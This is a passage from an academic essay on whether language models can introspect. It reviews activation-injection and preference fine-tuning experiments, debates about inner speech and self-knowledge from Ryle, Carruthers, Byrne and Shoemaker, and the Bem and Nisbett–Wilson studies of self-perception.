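Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrote the model's reply themselves so that the injection could not alter it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, let the injection alter the reply and measured how much the altered words revealed about the injection. Other researchers had linked the injected pattern to pain. The model read a neutral task and wrote its answer with the pattern on. In a new turn, it reported whether anything had changed and chose from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

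Each report came in two versions. In one, the model processed the transcript with the pattern added again to the task and answer. In the other, it processed the same words without the pattern. If the model named the emotion only in the first version, the altered words could not be the reason.

Models almost never answered correctly with the injected pattern when they had answered wrongly from the words alone. Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with three wordings, four strengths and three emotions, for 108 combinations in all, and 106 of them had no such trial. The larger Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Leaving the pattern on during the question and answer hardly helped, and at the usual strength no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

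However, the activations just before the report did contain the information, since a simple classifier could use them to tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller models could report the state correctly on every new task, even though the text was identical in all conditions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which introduced the method, describes the same pattern in eight open models. None could tell better than chance whether researchers had altered its computation, although the information it needed was inside the model.

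The pattern may not stand for pain. When Ferrara had a model complete "I feel:" with the pattern on at the usual strength, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed", and none mentioned physical pain. "Pain" might therefore be the wrong answer for a model in that state. But the models' answers rarely mentioned any change, so a wrong label can't explain most of the result. The result is also consistent with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding, since their Qwen model's answers also denied the injection until they gave it the right prompt.

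### Asking in a separate conversation

Researchers can also change a model's states by training it, and then ask about them in a context window that contains none of its earlier behaviour. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this in the experiment with condos and refrigerators. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and preferred the one with the higher total

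U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each *w* is one of his five random weights, between −100 and 100, and each *x* is a feature such as floor area or ceiling height, put on a common scale. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.

The researchers then had each model make new choices, one per context window, and used those choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. In other windows, they asked it to imagine making such a choice and report only the weights, so it had no choices to read back. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. General knowledge about condos can't explain this, because the correlations for the same models without the training were only 0.10 and −0.01.

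Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

Even so, Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also have trained it to describe Macbeth's preferences, without either ability drawing on the other. Morris and Plunkett call this kind of problem "causal bypassing," which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes as an intervention producing an accurate-looking report by a path that avoids the internal state. The preferences also may not be the model's own. A model that has learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings may have learned a fact about a character, much as it learns that he is a Scottish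 nobleman.

### When accurate reports appear

If each training example taught the choice and the description together, the two should improve together. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that they do not. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices, never on reports, and tested it along the way:

| Training step | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
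|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had learned most of the behaviour long before it could describe it. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their new preferences accurately, and two of them ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. Gemma-4 31B learned to report accurately without the delay, so not every model shows this lag.

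Atkinson and colleagues think the delay depends on where in the network the preferences are stored. They removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later version of Qwen3-32B stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the version at step 1,000. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, and its reports became markedly more accurate. Later layers can use what earlier layers have computed but not the reverse, so a preference stored too late may affect the choice without being available to the computation that puts it into words.

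They also looked for a common cause behind the choice and the report. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, starting from the early or the late version of Qwen3-32B. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two lists of scores, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

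The result is 1 if the two tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions and 0 if they rely on entirely different parts. It averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the others, choosing relied most on layer 49, which comes after the layer that reporting relied on most.

This is the best evidence so far against causal bypassing in this kind of experiment, but it has limits. The two groups' scores overlap, so the test cannot settle whether a single model's reports involve causal bypassing. Atkinson and colleagues allow that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly by some unrelated means. All the accurate models also started from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so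 part of the difference could come from the longer training. Finally, using the same knowledge to choose and to report is not quite self-observation, since someone who knows a friend's taste well can use that knowledge both to choose a present and to describe the taste.

### Prediction without written reasoning

A model can also report on an answer it has never written. In experiments by Binder and colleagues that allowed no written reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

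The advantage did not extend to longer answers. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. This fits self-simulation, since a model may be able to work out a short answer internally but not a long one. Plunkett and colleagues regard self-simulation as a very limited kind of introspection because it reveals what the model would say but not why.

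Only two of the four tasks in Introspect-Bench, the test that Naphade and colleagues used, prevent the model from answering by reading earlier output. In one, the model names a word in a reply it has not yet written. In the other, it predicts how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The remaining two tasks show the model text it has already produced. It must work out which prompt led to one of its replies, or guess a secret word from clues that another run of the same model wrote. Naphade and colleagues pool all four tasks when they report an overall advantage for self-prediction, so that result is weak evidence about reports made without reading earlier output.

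Even the word task varies in how much looking ahead it requires, and naming the first word requires almost none. The main text gives positions from the first word to the tenth, whereas the appendix gives the first three. The best score was 60.4%, by Llama 3.3 70B.

The dilemma task asks for more foresight. Naphade and colleagues compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: the model's decisions after written reasoning (*p*), its prediction of them without reasoning (*q*), and its immediate answer to the dilemma. They measured the distance between *p* and *q* as

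D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

and did the same for the immediate answer. Suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, predicts 70% and immediately answers 40%. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.03 for the prediction and 0.33 for the immediate answer. GPT-5.2's predictions were likewise much closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were.

Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But asking a model how it would decide after careful thought may simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their own analysis of Qwen3-32B offers some evidence for this. When asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the problem. If so, the prediction improves because the model answers the dilemma better, not because it knows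 more about itself.

### Tampering with the input

Singh and colleagues tested whether models that detect an injection into their activations can distinguish it from an odd prompt. They added a third kind of trial to the usual ones with and without an injection. In these new trials, the prompt contained a line such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi", and the activations were left unchanged. When Llama-3.1-70B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it often reported an injected thought in these trials too. It scored close to chance when prompt manipulation was added as a third answer. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any intervention.

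Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularities in general. This explains the results well, but the test may be too strict. Only two answers were available, and neither was a correct way to report a strange prompt. A person can also know that a tune is running through their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop that morning. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly note that a model might have access to a state and still be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that for any given injection, some prompt would probably produce nearly the same activations, and then no model could tell the two apart.

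Singh and colleagues have a stronger case against experiments that ask models to predict labels derived from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models sentences about everyday behaviour, labelled according to the activations they produced, and asked the models to label new sentences. One set of labels came from a classifier trained to recognise wrongdoing, so a model could predict them by judging whether "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong, without monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, so the new labels still depended on the activations but no longer on the morality of the sentence. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

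A second set of labels was based on the main ways in which activations vary. On these labels, a classifier that saw only the model's starting numbers did about as well as the model, as in the test with France and Rome. Neither result proves that the models lack access to their states. An arbitrary pattern of activations may be too hard to learn from a few hundred examples. But the original success no longer counts as evidence that they have this access.

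Singh and colleagues also argue that access to a state is not enough for introspection. Every task a language model performs uses its activations. A model judging the sentiment of a review draws on an internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls this introspection. In their view, introspection in the strong sense needs a second-order process, which takes another of the system's computations as its object. In people, damage or disruption can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance, which suggests that the two are separate. A comparable separation in a model would be good evidence of a second-order process, but showing it would require examining the model's mechanism as well as its answers.

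This standard is reasonable for introspection in the strong sense, though people may not meet it either. Singh and colleagues accept that weaker, inferential kinds of introspection exist, and they criticize only claims of the strong kind.

### Reading oneself or rereading the text

If nobody injects anything, the text *t* and the weights determine the activations *h*, so a report that draws on the cache might seem to be just another way of rereading the text. Conversely, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts lead to different activations, and they give a method for recovering the exact text from the activations. So for anyone who knows the weights, the text and the activations carry the same information.

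This causes trouble for one way of stating privileged access. Singh and colleagues require that the text reveal little about the correct label *y*, while the activations reveal a lot. But if *y* depends on *h*, and the weights are fixed, then *t* determines *y* completely:

I(t; y) = I(h; y) = H(y)

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The requirement can be met only for an observer who doesn't know the weights, which seems to be what they intend. An injection is different, because it adds something to *h* that neither the text nor the weights determine.

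The two kinds of reading differ even when the same information is available to both. In the couplet about the carrot, Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations contained a pattern for "rabbit" before it began the second line. The text implies this pattern only in the sense that a model with those weights would compute it. A later step that looks up "carrot" in the cache rereads the text, while one that uses the stored "rabbit" pattern draws on the model's earlier processing. A single report can involve both. To find out which one a report depends on, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change the stored result, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

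The contrast is also less sharp for a model than for a person, because a model with the same weights returns to its earlier state when it rereads its text, while someone rereading an old letter may react quite differently from when they wrote it. But this doesn't mean the model can report that state. Ferrara's models had the injected state in their caches and still reported no change. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a differently trained version of Qwen to compute the cache for the first exchange and then switched back to the original, the probability of reporting an intervention rose by only 0.8 points. Answers to unrelated questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by an average of 11.9 points.

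Even when no one tampers with the cache, the visible text may not determine its contents. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that write a block of reasoning, summarise it, and then continue with the block hidden. The models keep the summary's cache entries, which they computed while they could still see the block. When the researchers recomputed those entries from the visible text alone, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The summary's wording was unchanged, so the original entries must have held useful information from the hidden reasoning.

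That experiment measured mathematical performance, but researchers could use the same set-up to test self-report. They could ask a model which approaches it had tried in the hidden block, once with the original entries and once with the recomputed ones. If its answers were more accurate with the original entries, it would be reporting something about its earlier reasoning that it could not have found by rereading the visible text.

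## How people may learn their own thoughts from inner speech

A model that rereads its own text learns about itself through words, and people may do something similar when they talk silently to themselves. Comșa and Shanahan hint at the parallel with their epigraph, a line from the novelist E.M. Forster: "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" They also mention a "self-referential inner monologue" as one way in which people might turn their understanding of other minds on themselves. They take no position on how people actually introspect, so the following argument goes further than they do:

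1. People learn some of what they think by "hearing" their inner speech.
2. Inner speech is a product of thought, not the thought itself.
3. Learning what one thinks in this way is introspection.
4. A model that reads its own output learns about its state in relevantly the same way.
5. So a model that reads its own output can be introspecting.

Without premise 4, the argument would apply only to people. Premise 1 is modest, since someone can accept it and still believe that people know most of their thoughts in some other way.

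### Three accounts of overhearing oneself

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle held that people find out about themselves in much the same ways as they find out about others. The philosopher Alex Byrne explains this view in a review of a later book, *The Opacity of Mind*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People can learn what they are thinking from their own "silent soliloquy", much as they learn what someone else is thinking by hearing them speak, so they don't have to watch their own behaviour to discover that they are thinking about the weather. Ryle allowed that people usually have more evidence about themselves than about others, but he thought this was only a difference of degree, and that some things are easier to find out about someone else.

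Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) develops Ryle's idea with evidence from cognitive science. Carruthers argues that people have a single "mindreading" faculty for working out what anyone, including themselves, thinks, wants or intends. It receives only what the senses and the imagination supply. People therefore have to interpret their own inner speech, mental pictures, circumstances and behaviour to learn what they think, because the faculty never receives the thought itself. Carruthers calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. It covers judging, deciding and most other kinds of thinking, but not sensations, images and some current feelings of wanting or liking, which he thinks people know without interpretation.

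Carruthers offers an explanation in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011) for why interpreting oneself doesn't feel like interpretation. When we listen to someone else, we allow that they may be lying or that we may have misunderstood, and if the meaning seems doubtful, we slow down and consider alternatives. When we interpret ourselves, he suggests, the mindreading faculty relies on two built-in rules: if someone thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not in it, they are not. Because these rules leave no room for doubt about oneself, the faculty accepts its first interpretation of a silent sentence, and the person never notices interpreting it.

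Byrne's own account, in *Knowing that I am Thinking* (2011), needs no special faculty for self-knowledge. By "thinking" he means what people ask about when they offer a penny for your thoughts, such as pondering, musing or daydreaming. Bar-On and Ochs (2018), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, quote the rule he proposes:

> If the inner voice speaks about x, believe that you are thinking about x.

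A person can use the rule without already knowing what they are thinking, because it starts from the inner voice and what the voice is about. Byrne compares it with a rule for learning about someone else: if Kylie speaks about x, believe that Kylie is thinking about x. A listener can mishear Kylie or mistake another person's voice for hers. Byrne argues that these errors do not arise with the inner voice, so the resulting beliefs are more likely to be knowledge. Nobody else can hear a person's inner voice, so only the person who has it can use the method.

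Byrne does not think there is literally an inner voice. The mind represents the sounds of sentences, which makes it seem as if someone were speaking. People can therefore only try to follow the rule, but he thinks trying is enough to give them knowledge.

Byrne remarks that if a woman mistakes someone else's voice for her inner one, her belief that she is thinking about water will still be true, because she cannot understand words about water without thinking about it. Bar-On and Ochs object that if this explains why the rule works, inner speech has no particular role, because the source of the words makes no difference. The woman could just as well follow the rule "If Kylie speaks about x, believe that you are thinking about x", or use words on a page. Byrne replies that his rule does not guarantee a true belief.

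A model could use this kind of guarantee only for reports about the topic of what it reads. If it read a sentence about elephants and reported that it was processing something about elephants, it would be right no matter who wrote the sentence. But a report about its sampling temperature could still be wrong if someone else wrote the sentence.

### Whether people find out by listening

Carruthers's main evidence is that people make confident mistakes about their own current thoughts. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some are led to think they have little choice, and others sign a form saying they are writing it freely. Only the second group reports weaker opposition afterwards, or even support, although their arguments are usually no better than the first group's. If researchers first ask the second group how important the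 issue is, these students play down its importance instead, and then express as much opposition as before.

Carruthers infers that these students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and that they silently try out possible answers and choose one that relieves the feeling. He argues that if they could also consult their real belief directly, they would notice that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

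This is fairly good evidence that people sometimes interpret themselves, but weaker evidence that they learn their thoughts from inner speech. The students can also draw on their essay and their feelings, and the experiment did not observe the silent rehearsal, which is part of Carruthers's explanation. A comment published with Carruthers's article adds that such mistakes show only that people are fallible about their thoughts, and that they could still know their own thoughts much better than other people's.

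Some of Carruthers's opponents, including Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman, accept that people sometimes learn their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, but think that at other times people have direct access to them. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when people use which method. The argument about models needs only some cases of learning by interpretation, so this objection does not affect it, though it may be a problem for his opponents.

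The same comment raises a deeper objection. Suppose I silently say "University fees should not be raised" and conclude that I believe it. I seem to need a reason to think that I usually believe what I say in inner speech. But I could have checked this only if I had another way of knowing my beliefs, so interpretation would depend on the direct access it was meant to replace.

The comment also suggests that Carruthers may not mean an inference from premises that the person has to justify. Another possible reply comes from Ryle, who thought that people learn to study their own talk by first joining in the discussion of anyone's talk. They could learn from others that speakers usually believe what they say, and then apply this to themselves. Gemini was in a similar position, since it could have learned how temperature affects writing without ever checking its own setting.

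Sydney Shoemaker rejected the idea that self-knowledge is a kind of observation. The things people observe generally exist whether or not people observe them. If beliefs were like this, an intelligent, rational person who understood what beliefs are might still be able to learn about their own beliefs only by watching their own behaviour. Shoemaker called such a person "self-blind" and argued that no such person could exist.

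Shoemaker imagined a man, George, who is supposed to be self-blind and thinks it is raining. George can see that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." So if someone asks whether he believes it is raining, he will say yes whenever he would say that it is raining. He will answer every such question as a person with ordinary self-knowledge would, and Shoemaker saw no reason to deny that George has it too. He concluded that a rational person who believes something can thereby know that they believe it.

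Byrne could agree that George doesn't need to look inward but add that he still follows a method. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne discusses another of his rules, "if p, believe that you believe that p". Under this rule, George considers the weather to find out whether he believes it is raining. The philosopher Matthew Boyle has called this inference "mad", because rain is not evidence about anyone's beliefs. Yet the rule leads to the right answer even when p is false. Someone who mistakenly thinks that Carruthers was born in Uganda is still right if she concludes that she believes it.

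Carruthers uses a similar approach for perception but thinks it fails for belief. If I ask myself whether whales are mammals, the answer may come as a sentence in inner speech. He thinks the account then becomes a different theory, on which people express their beliefs. If the answer comes as a silent judgement instead, he thinks some inner sense would have to detect it before the rule could apply. Byrne replies that people reason from their beliefs all the time without needing an inner sense to detect them, so it is unclear why this reasoning should need one. His reply seems right, and if so, people can learn what they believe without listening to their inner speech.

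However, Shoemaker's argument is about belief, and it is compatible with premise 1. George's answers about the weather do not explain how he would know that he had just been daydreaming about rain. Temperature is even further from Shoemaker's cases, because a model can easily have the self-blindness about its temperature that Shoemaker thought a rational person could not have about their beliefs. When simply asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually denied having one, and it identified the high setting correctly only after writing a sentence that it could examine.

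Another objection is that people who talk to themselves are speakers as well as listeners. Someone who silently says "I must get to the bank" does not have to work out whether they meant a river bank or a place that keeps money, because they are the one who meant it. Bar-On and Ochs discuss a theory of this kind by Johannes Roessler, who draws on Ryle's remark that people can be "alive to" what they are doing. For Roessler, inner speech is something a person does, and their intention in doing it explains how they know what they are thinking without observing the result or gathering evidence.

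Carruthers would say that the person accepts the first interpretation of "bank" without questioning it. That explains why they feel no doubt, but not why the interpretation is usually correct. He could add that the person has other private evidence, such as having just pictured an empty wallet. Roessler's explanation is simpler for words that people choose deliberately, but Carruthers's is more convincing for remarks that seem to come to mind unprompted, where it is harder to find an intention from which the person could know what they meant.

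Bar-On and Ochs favour another view, on which someone who exclaims "Oh for some tea!" is expressing a desire for tea and need not hear the exclamation to learn about the desire. On Ryle's account, a person can infer the same desire from hearing the exclamation or from seeing themselves fill the kettle. Bar-On and Ochs think this account misses what is special about a person's authority on their own mind.

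If either alternative is right about ordinary thinking, premise 1 applies mainly to unusual cases, in which people's own words surprise them. Neither alternative would explain how a model could know its own temperature. A model might intend to write about haggis, or do something close to intending it, but it does not set its temperature by intending to, and "Relentless hordes stampeded" is not an attempt to express a number.

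### Whether the words are the thought

Premise 2 treats inner speech as a product of thought. Byrne's chapter, *Knowing that I am thinking*, begins with a passage from Plato in which Socrates instead says that the soul, when it thinks, is simply talking to itself, and that an opinion is a word spoken silently. On this view, inner speech is thought, so a person who hears the sentence is aware of the thought itself and is not learning about a mental state from its effects.

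People can clearly have inner speech without the matching thought. Roessler argues against Byrne's rule with the example of someone who silently recites a war poem. The inner voice speaks about war, but the person may not be thinking about war. Ryle made a similar point in his later work, where he said that Pythagoras would not be thinking if he let his mind wander while reciting proverbs and bits of the multiplication table under his breath.

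These examples show that saying words silently is not enough for thinking, but the words could still sometimes be the thinking. Someone who adds up a bill by silently saying each subtotal may have no separate thought that the words report, and might not be able to do the sum without them.

Carruthers treats a silent sentence as evidence from which the mindreading faculty infers a judgement or decision, so he has to deny that the sentence is itself one. "I'll call her tomorrow" might express a decision or a vague hope, or the person might be rehearsing a line for later, and the sentence alone is not enough to tell which. He accepts the surprising consequence that people have hardly any conscious thoughts of these kinds. They are conscious of the sentence, but they have to interpret it to know the thought behind it.

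Inferentialists hold that people infer their thoughts from inner speech. If inner speech is a product of thought, this may seem paradoxical, because people would apparently need to know a thought before they could put it into words, but would then not need the words to discover it. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, considers how inferentialists can avoid this paradox. They can say that the thought produces the words without the person knowing it first. Language models make this easier to accept, since a model's activations determine how likely each token is without the model first having to identify what those activations represent.

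Premise 2 therefore seems true of only some inner speech. The elephant case fits it better than many human examples do, because the sentence about relentless hordes is plainly an effect of the temperature setting and not the setting itself. But the better a case fits premise 2, the less it resembles the cases in which people are most clearly aware of their own thoughts, such as doing a sum in words.

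### Whether Carruthers would call it introspection

Carruthers is the strongest supporter of premise 1, but he would reject premise 3. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he contrasts his theory with three others on which people can introspect their propositional attitudes, which are states whose content can be put into a sentence, such as judging that whales are mammals or wanting it to rain. He allows that people introspect what they perceive and imagine, including inner speech. But he thinks they learn what their attitudes are through "swift unconscious self-interpretation". He concludes that people can introspect some events in deliberate reasoning, but not their attitudes.

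On this view, a person learns that they oppose higher fees by becoming aware of a silent sentence and then interpreting it. Only becoming aware of the sentence is introspection. They interpret it with the same faculty they use to work out what a friend thinks from what the friend says.

This disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan use the word for self-knowledge gained by applying one's understanding of other minds to oneself, and say their lightweight definition matches theories of this kind. Singh and colleagues cite Carruthers and Byrne for the weaker, inferential kind of introspection, and describe its requirements as comparatively easy to meet. Anyone who adopts the broader usage can keep premise 3, but can no longer cite Carruthers as holding that people introspect their thoughts.

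Carruthers's distinction also shows a difference between people and Gemini that the broader usage hides. When people learn what they think from inner speech, they interpret something they introspect. Gemini interprets a sentence in its context window, which it takes in as it would a sentence from anyone else. Carruthers says this interpretation is not introspection, and nothing in the elephant case corresponds to the awareness of inner speech that he does count as introspection.

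A defender of premise 3 could reply that people value introspection for its reliability. Byrne's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two easily confused questions, whether access to a mental state is interpretive and whether it is privileged. Access is interpretive if a person can know about the state only by relying on background knowledge of their circumstances, behaviour or other recent mental life. Such access can still be privileged, because people may get this background knowledge much more easily about themselves. Someone with direct access could also still make many mistakes. Only infallible self-knowledge would rule out interpretation, and few philosophers now believe in it.

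A person who learns their own thoughts by interpretation can still know them better than outsiders do. But if they interpret themselves with the same faculty they use on other people, this advantage must come from the evidence they have.

### Private speech and public text

According to Carruthers, people do have evidence about themselves that others lack. Knowledge of one's own thoughts differs from knowledge of other people's only because some sensory information, such as inner speech and visual imagery, is available to one person alone. Let *M* be a thought, *D* what everyone present can observe, and *S* the person's inner speech and imagery. The person and an observer can then base their judgements on different probabilities:

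- the person: P(M | D, S)
- an observer: P(M | D)

Suppose a woman is waiting silently at a bus stop, and an observer would put the chance that she is thinking about her job interview at 10%. Her inner voice then mentions the interview. If it does so 90% of the time when she is thinking about the interview and 5% of the time when she is not, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

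The figures are invented, and a real person would feel much surer. But the example shows how someone can know more about herself than an observer does while reasoning in exactly the same way. The observer doesn't hear her inner speech, so the observer's estimate stays at 10%. Carruthers warns that more evidence doesn't always make people more reliable, since they can misread it.

For a model that judges its temperature from a transcript *T*, the comparison is different:

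- the model: P(M | T)
- a reader of the same transcript: P(M | T)

The model or an outside reader may be better at judging the text, but both have the same evidence. Carruthers's theory therefore gives little support to premise 4. On his view, people learn their own thoughts by the same method outsiders use, but they also have private data. A model that reads a visible transcript shares both its method and its data with outsiders. If the model also draws on its cached activations, it may have something that an ordinary reader lacks, but then it is no longer learning about itself only by reading its output.

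One could reply that introspection does not require privacy. If the woman at the bus stop muttered about the interview and a stranger heard her, her mindreading faculty could still interpret the spoken sentence in the same way as a silent one. Forster's line is about this kind of case, since it mentions "what I say". If she learns what she is thinking from her muttering, and this counts as introspection, there is a stronger case that a model reading its own visible text is introspecting too.

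But her case now looks much like that of the woman who discovers her anger in a mirror, since the stranger could use the same sign. People who hesitate to call this introspection presumably think it matters how she comes by the sentence. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* reflects the same idea by describing inner speech as often available to introspection, which means that each person can know about their own inner speech in a way that others can't.

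This special way of knowing does not depend on keeping the words secret. If a device displayed the woman's inner speech on a screen, the stranger could learn every word by reading it, but the woman would still be aware of it in the way she always had been. By contrast, two models that receive the same transcript take it in by the same process, even if only one of them wrote it.

The argument from human practice therefore doesn't establish that Gemini was introspecting. It is more effective against people who exclude the elephant case only because a sentence comes between the state and the report. If they accept that people can introspect their thoughts by interpreting inner speech, they need another reason to treat the model differently. The way people become aware of their inner speech would be such a reason. Hiding the model's text from the user would make the evidence private, but the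 reason would still apply because the model would read that text in the same way as any other.

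## What experiments show about people reading themselves

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people learn about themselves from evidence that outsiders could also use. Most of their experiments concern behaviour or speech aloud rather than inner speech. The experiments are mainly relevant to premise 1 of the argument from inner speech, that people learn some of their thoughts by "hearing" what they silently say, and to premise 4, that a model reading its own output learns about itself in relevantly the same way.

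### Guessing what someone else enjoyed

In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks more highly. Festinger argued that lying for so little money is uncomfortable, and that the students eased the discomfort by deciding they had liked the tasks. Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that the students had simply drawn the same conclusion about themselves that an onlooker would. An onlooker would assume that a student who praised the tasks for $1 probably meant it, but that one who did so for $20 may have just wanted the money.

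Bem tested this by playing other students a recorded description of one participant's session and asking them to estimate how much he had enjoyed the tasks. Their estimates were also higher when they heard he was paid $1. The listeners knew nothing of his feelings, so Bem saw no need to credit the participants with "a fount of privileged knowledge". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) quotes this phrase from him.

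Critics objected that a participant knows what he thought beforehand and an observer doesn't. Bem and McConnell replied in 1970 with an essay experiment like the one about tuition fees. Nisbett and Wilson recount that the researchers asked students whose opinions had shifted what they had thought a week earlier. The students gave their new opinion as the old one, so they were no longer using whatever they had known about their earlier view.

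Still, the match that Bem found is evidence that people could learn their attitudes from their behaviour, but not that they do, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons. A woman who feels cold and a friend who sees her shivering will both say that she is cold. The observers' answers also depend on how researchers direct their attention. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person attributed the behaviour to that person's motives, while those who focused on the situation attributed it to outside pressures.

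If Bem is right, people sometimes treat their own behaviour as an outsider would, so the way Gemini judged its temperature is less strange than it looks. This gives some support to premise 4 but none to premise 1, since the evidence in Bem's account is what the students did and how much they were paid, not anything they silently said.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson asked people what had caused their own responses. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

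In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, say, a detergent. Memorising the relevant pair doubled the average rate of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said they had probably had an effect. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson calculated

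awareness ratio = (people who reported an influence) / (people the pair actually influenced)

They estimated the denominator by comparing students who had memorised the word pair with students who hadn't. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words, so for some words no one reported a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than were estimated to have been influenced.

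Outsiders who had only read a description of the study guessed which pairs would matter. Their guesses agreed with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students had judged which causes were plausible, as anyone could, rather than consulting any memory of how they reached an answer.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* also reports the most detailed comparison, an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other women, who had not seen the file, said how such details would affect them.

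| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On the first three ratings, the outsiders were about as inaccurate as the readers, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that outsiders know us well. Both groups were right about intelligence (the outsiders' answers had a 0.98 correlation with the real effects), presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence and spilling coffee doesn't.

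These correlations are imprecise because each apparently rests on only five averages, one for each detail. With five points, a value of 0.14 is compatible with anything from about −0.85 to 0.91. The experiment also measured each effect by comparing groups, so it could not check whether any one reader was right about herself. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson also chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, though they admit their own predictions about what would influence people were no better.

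They also proposed a new standard for awareness of one's mental processes, which requires a person's report to be both correct and more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues later gave a similar definition for AI, but theirs limits computation and gives the observer much more information.

In one respect, the elephant case resembles these experiments more than it resembles inner speech. Gemini had to name a cause for the style of its sentence, and it picked a plausible one. The models that Song and colleagues tested made the corresponding mistake when they attributed crazy sentences to a high temperature, although the user had asked for crazy sentences. That similarity supports premise 4, but it is a poor reason to call what the models do introspection, because Nisbett and Wilson deny that their participants were introspecting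 even when their explanations were right.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether people know their current thoughts. A reader who didn't know why she liked the applicant presumably still knew that she did. Nisbett and Wilson cite the psychologist George Miller's view that people are conscious of the result of thinking but not the process. They also accept that people might describe a process more accurately if researchers told them to pay attention to it and then interrupted it while it was happening.

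### Hearing a word one did not say

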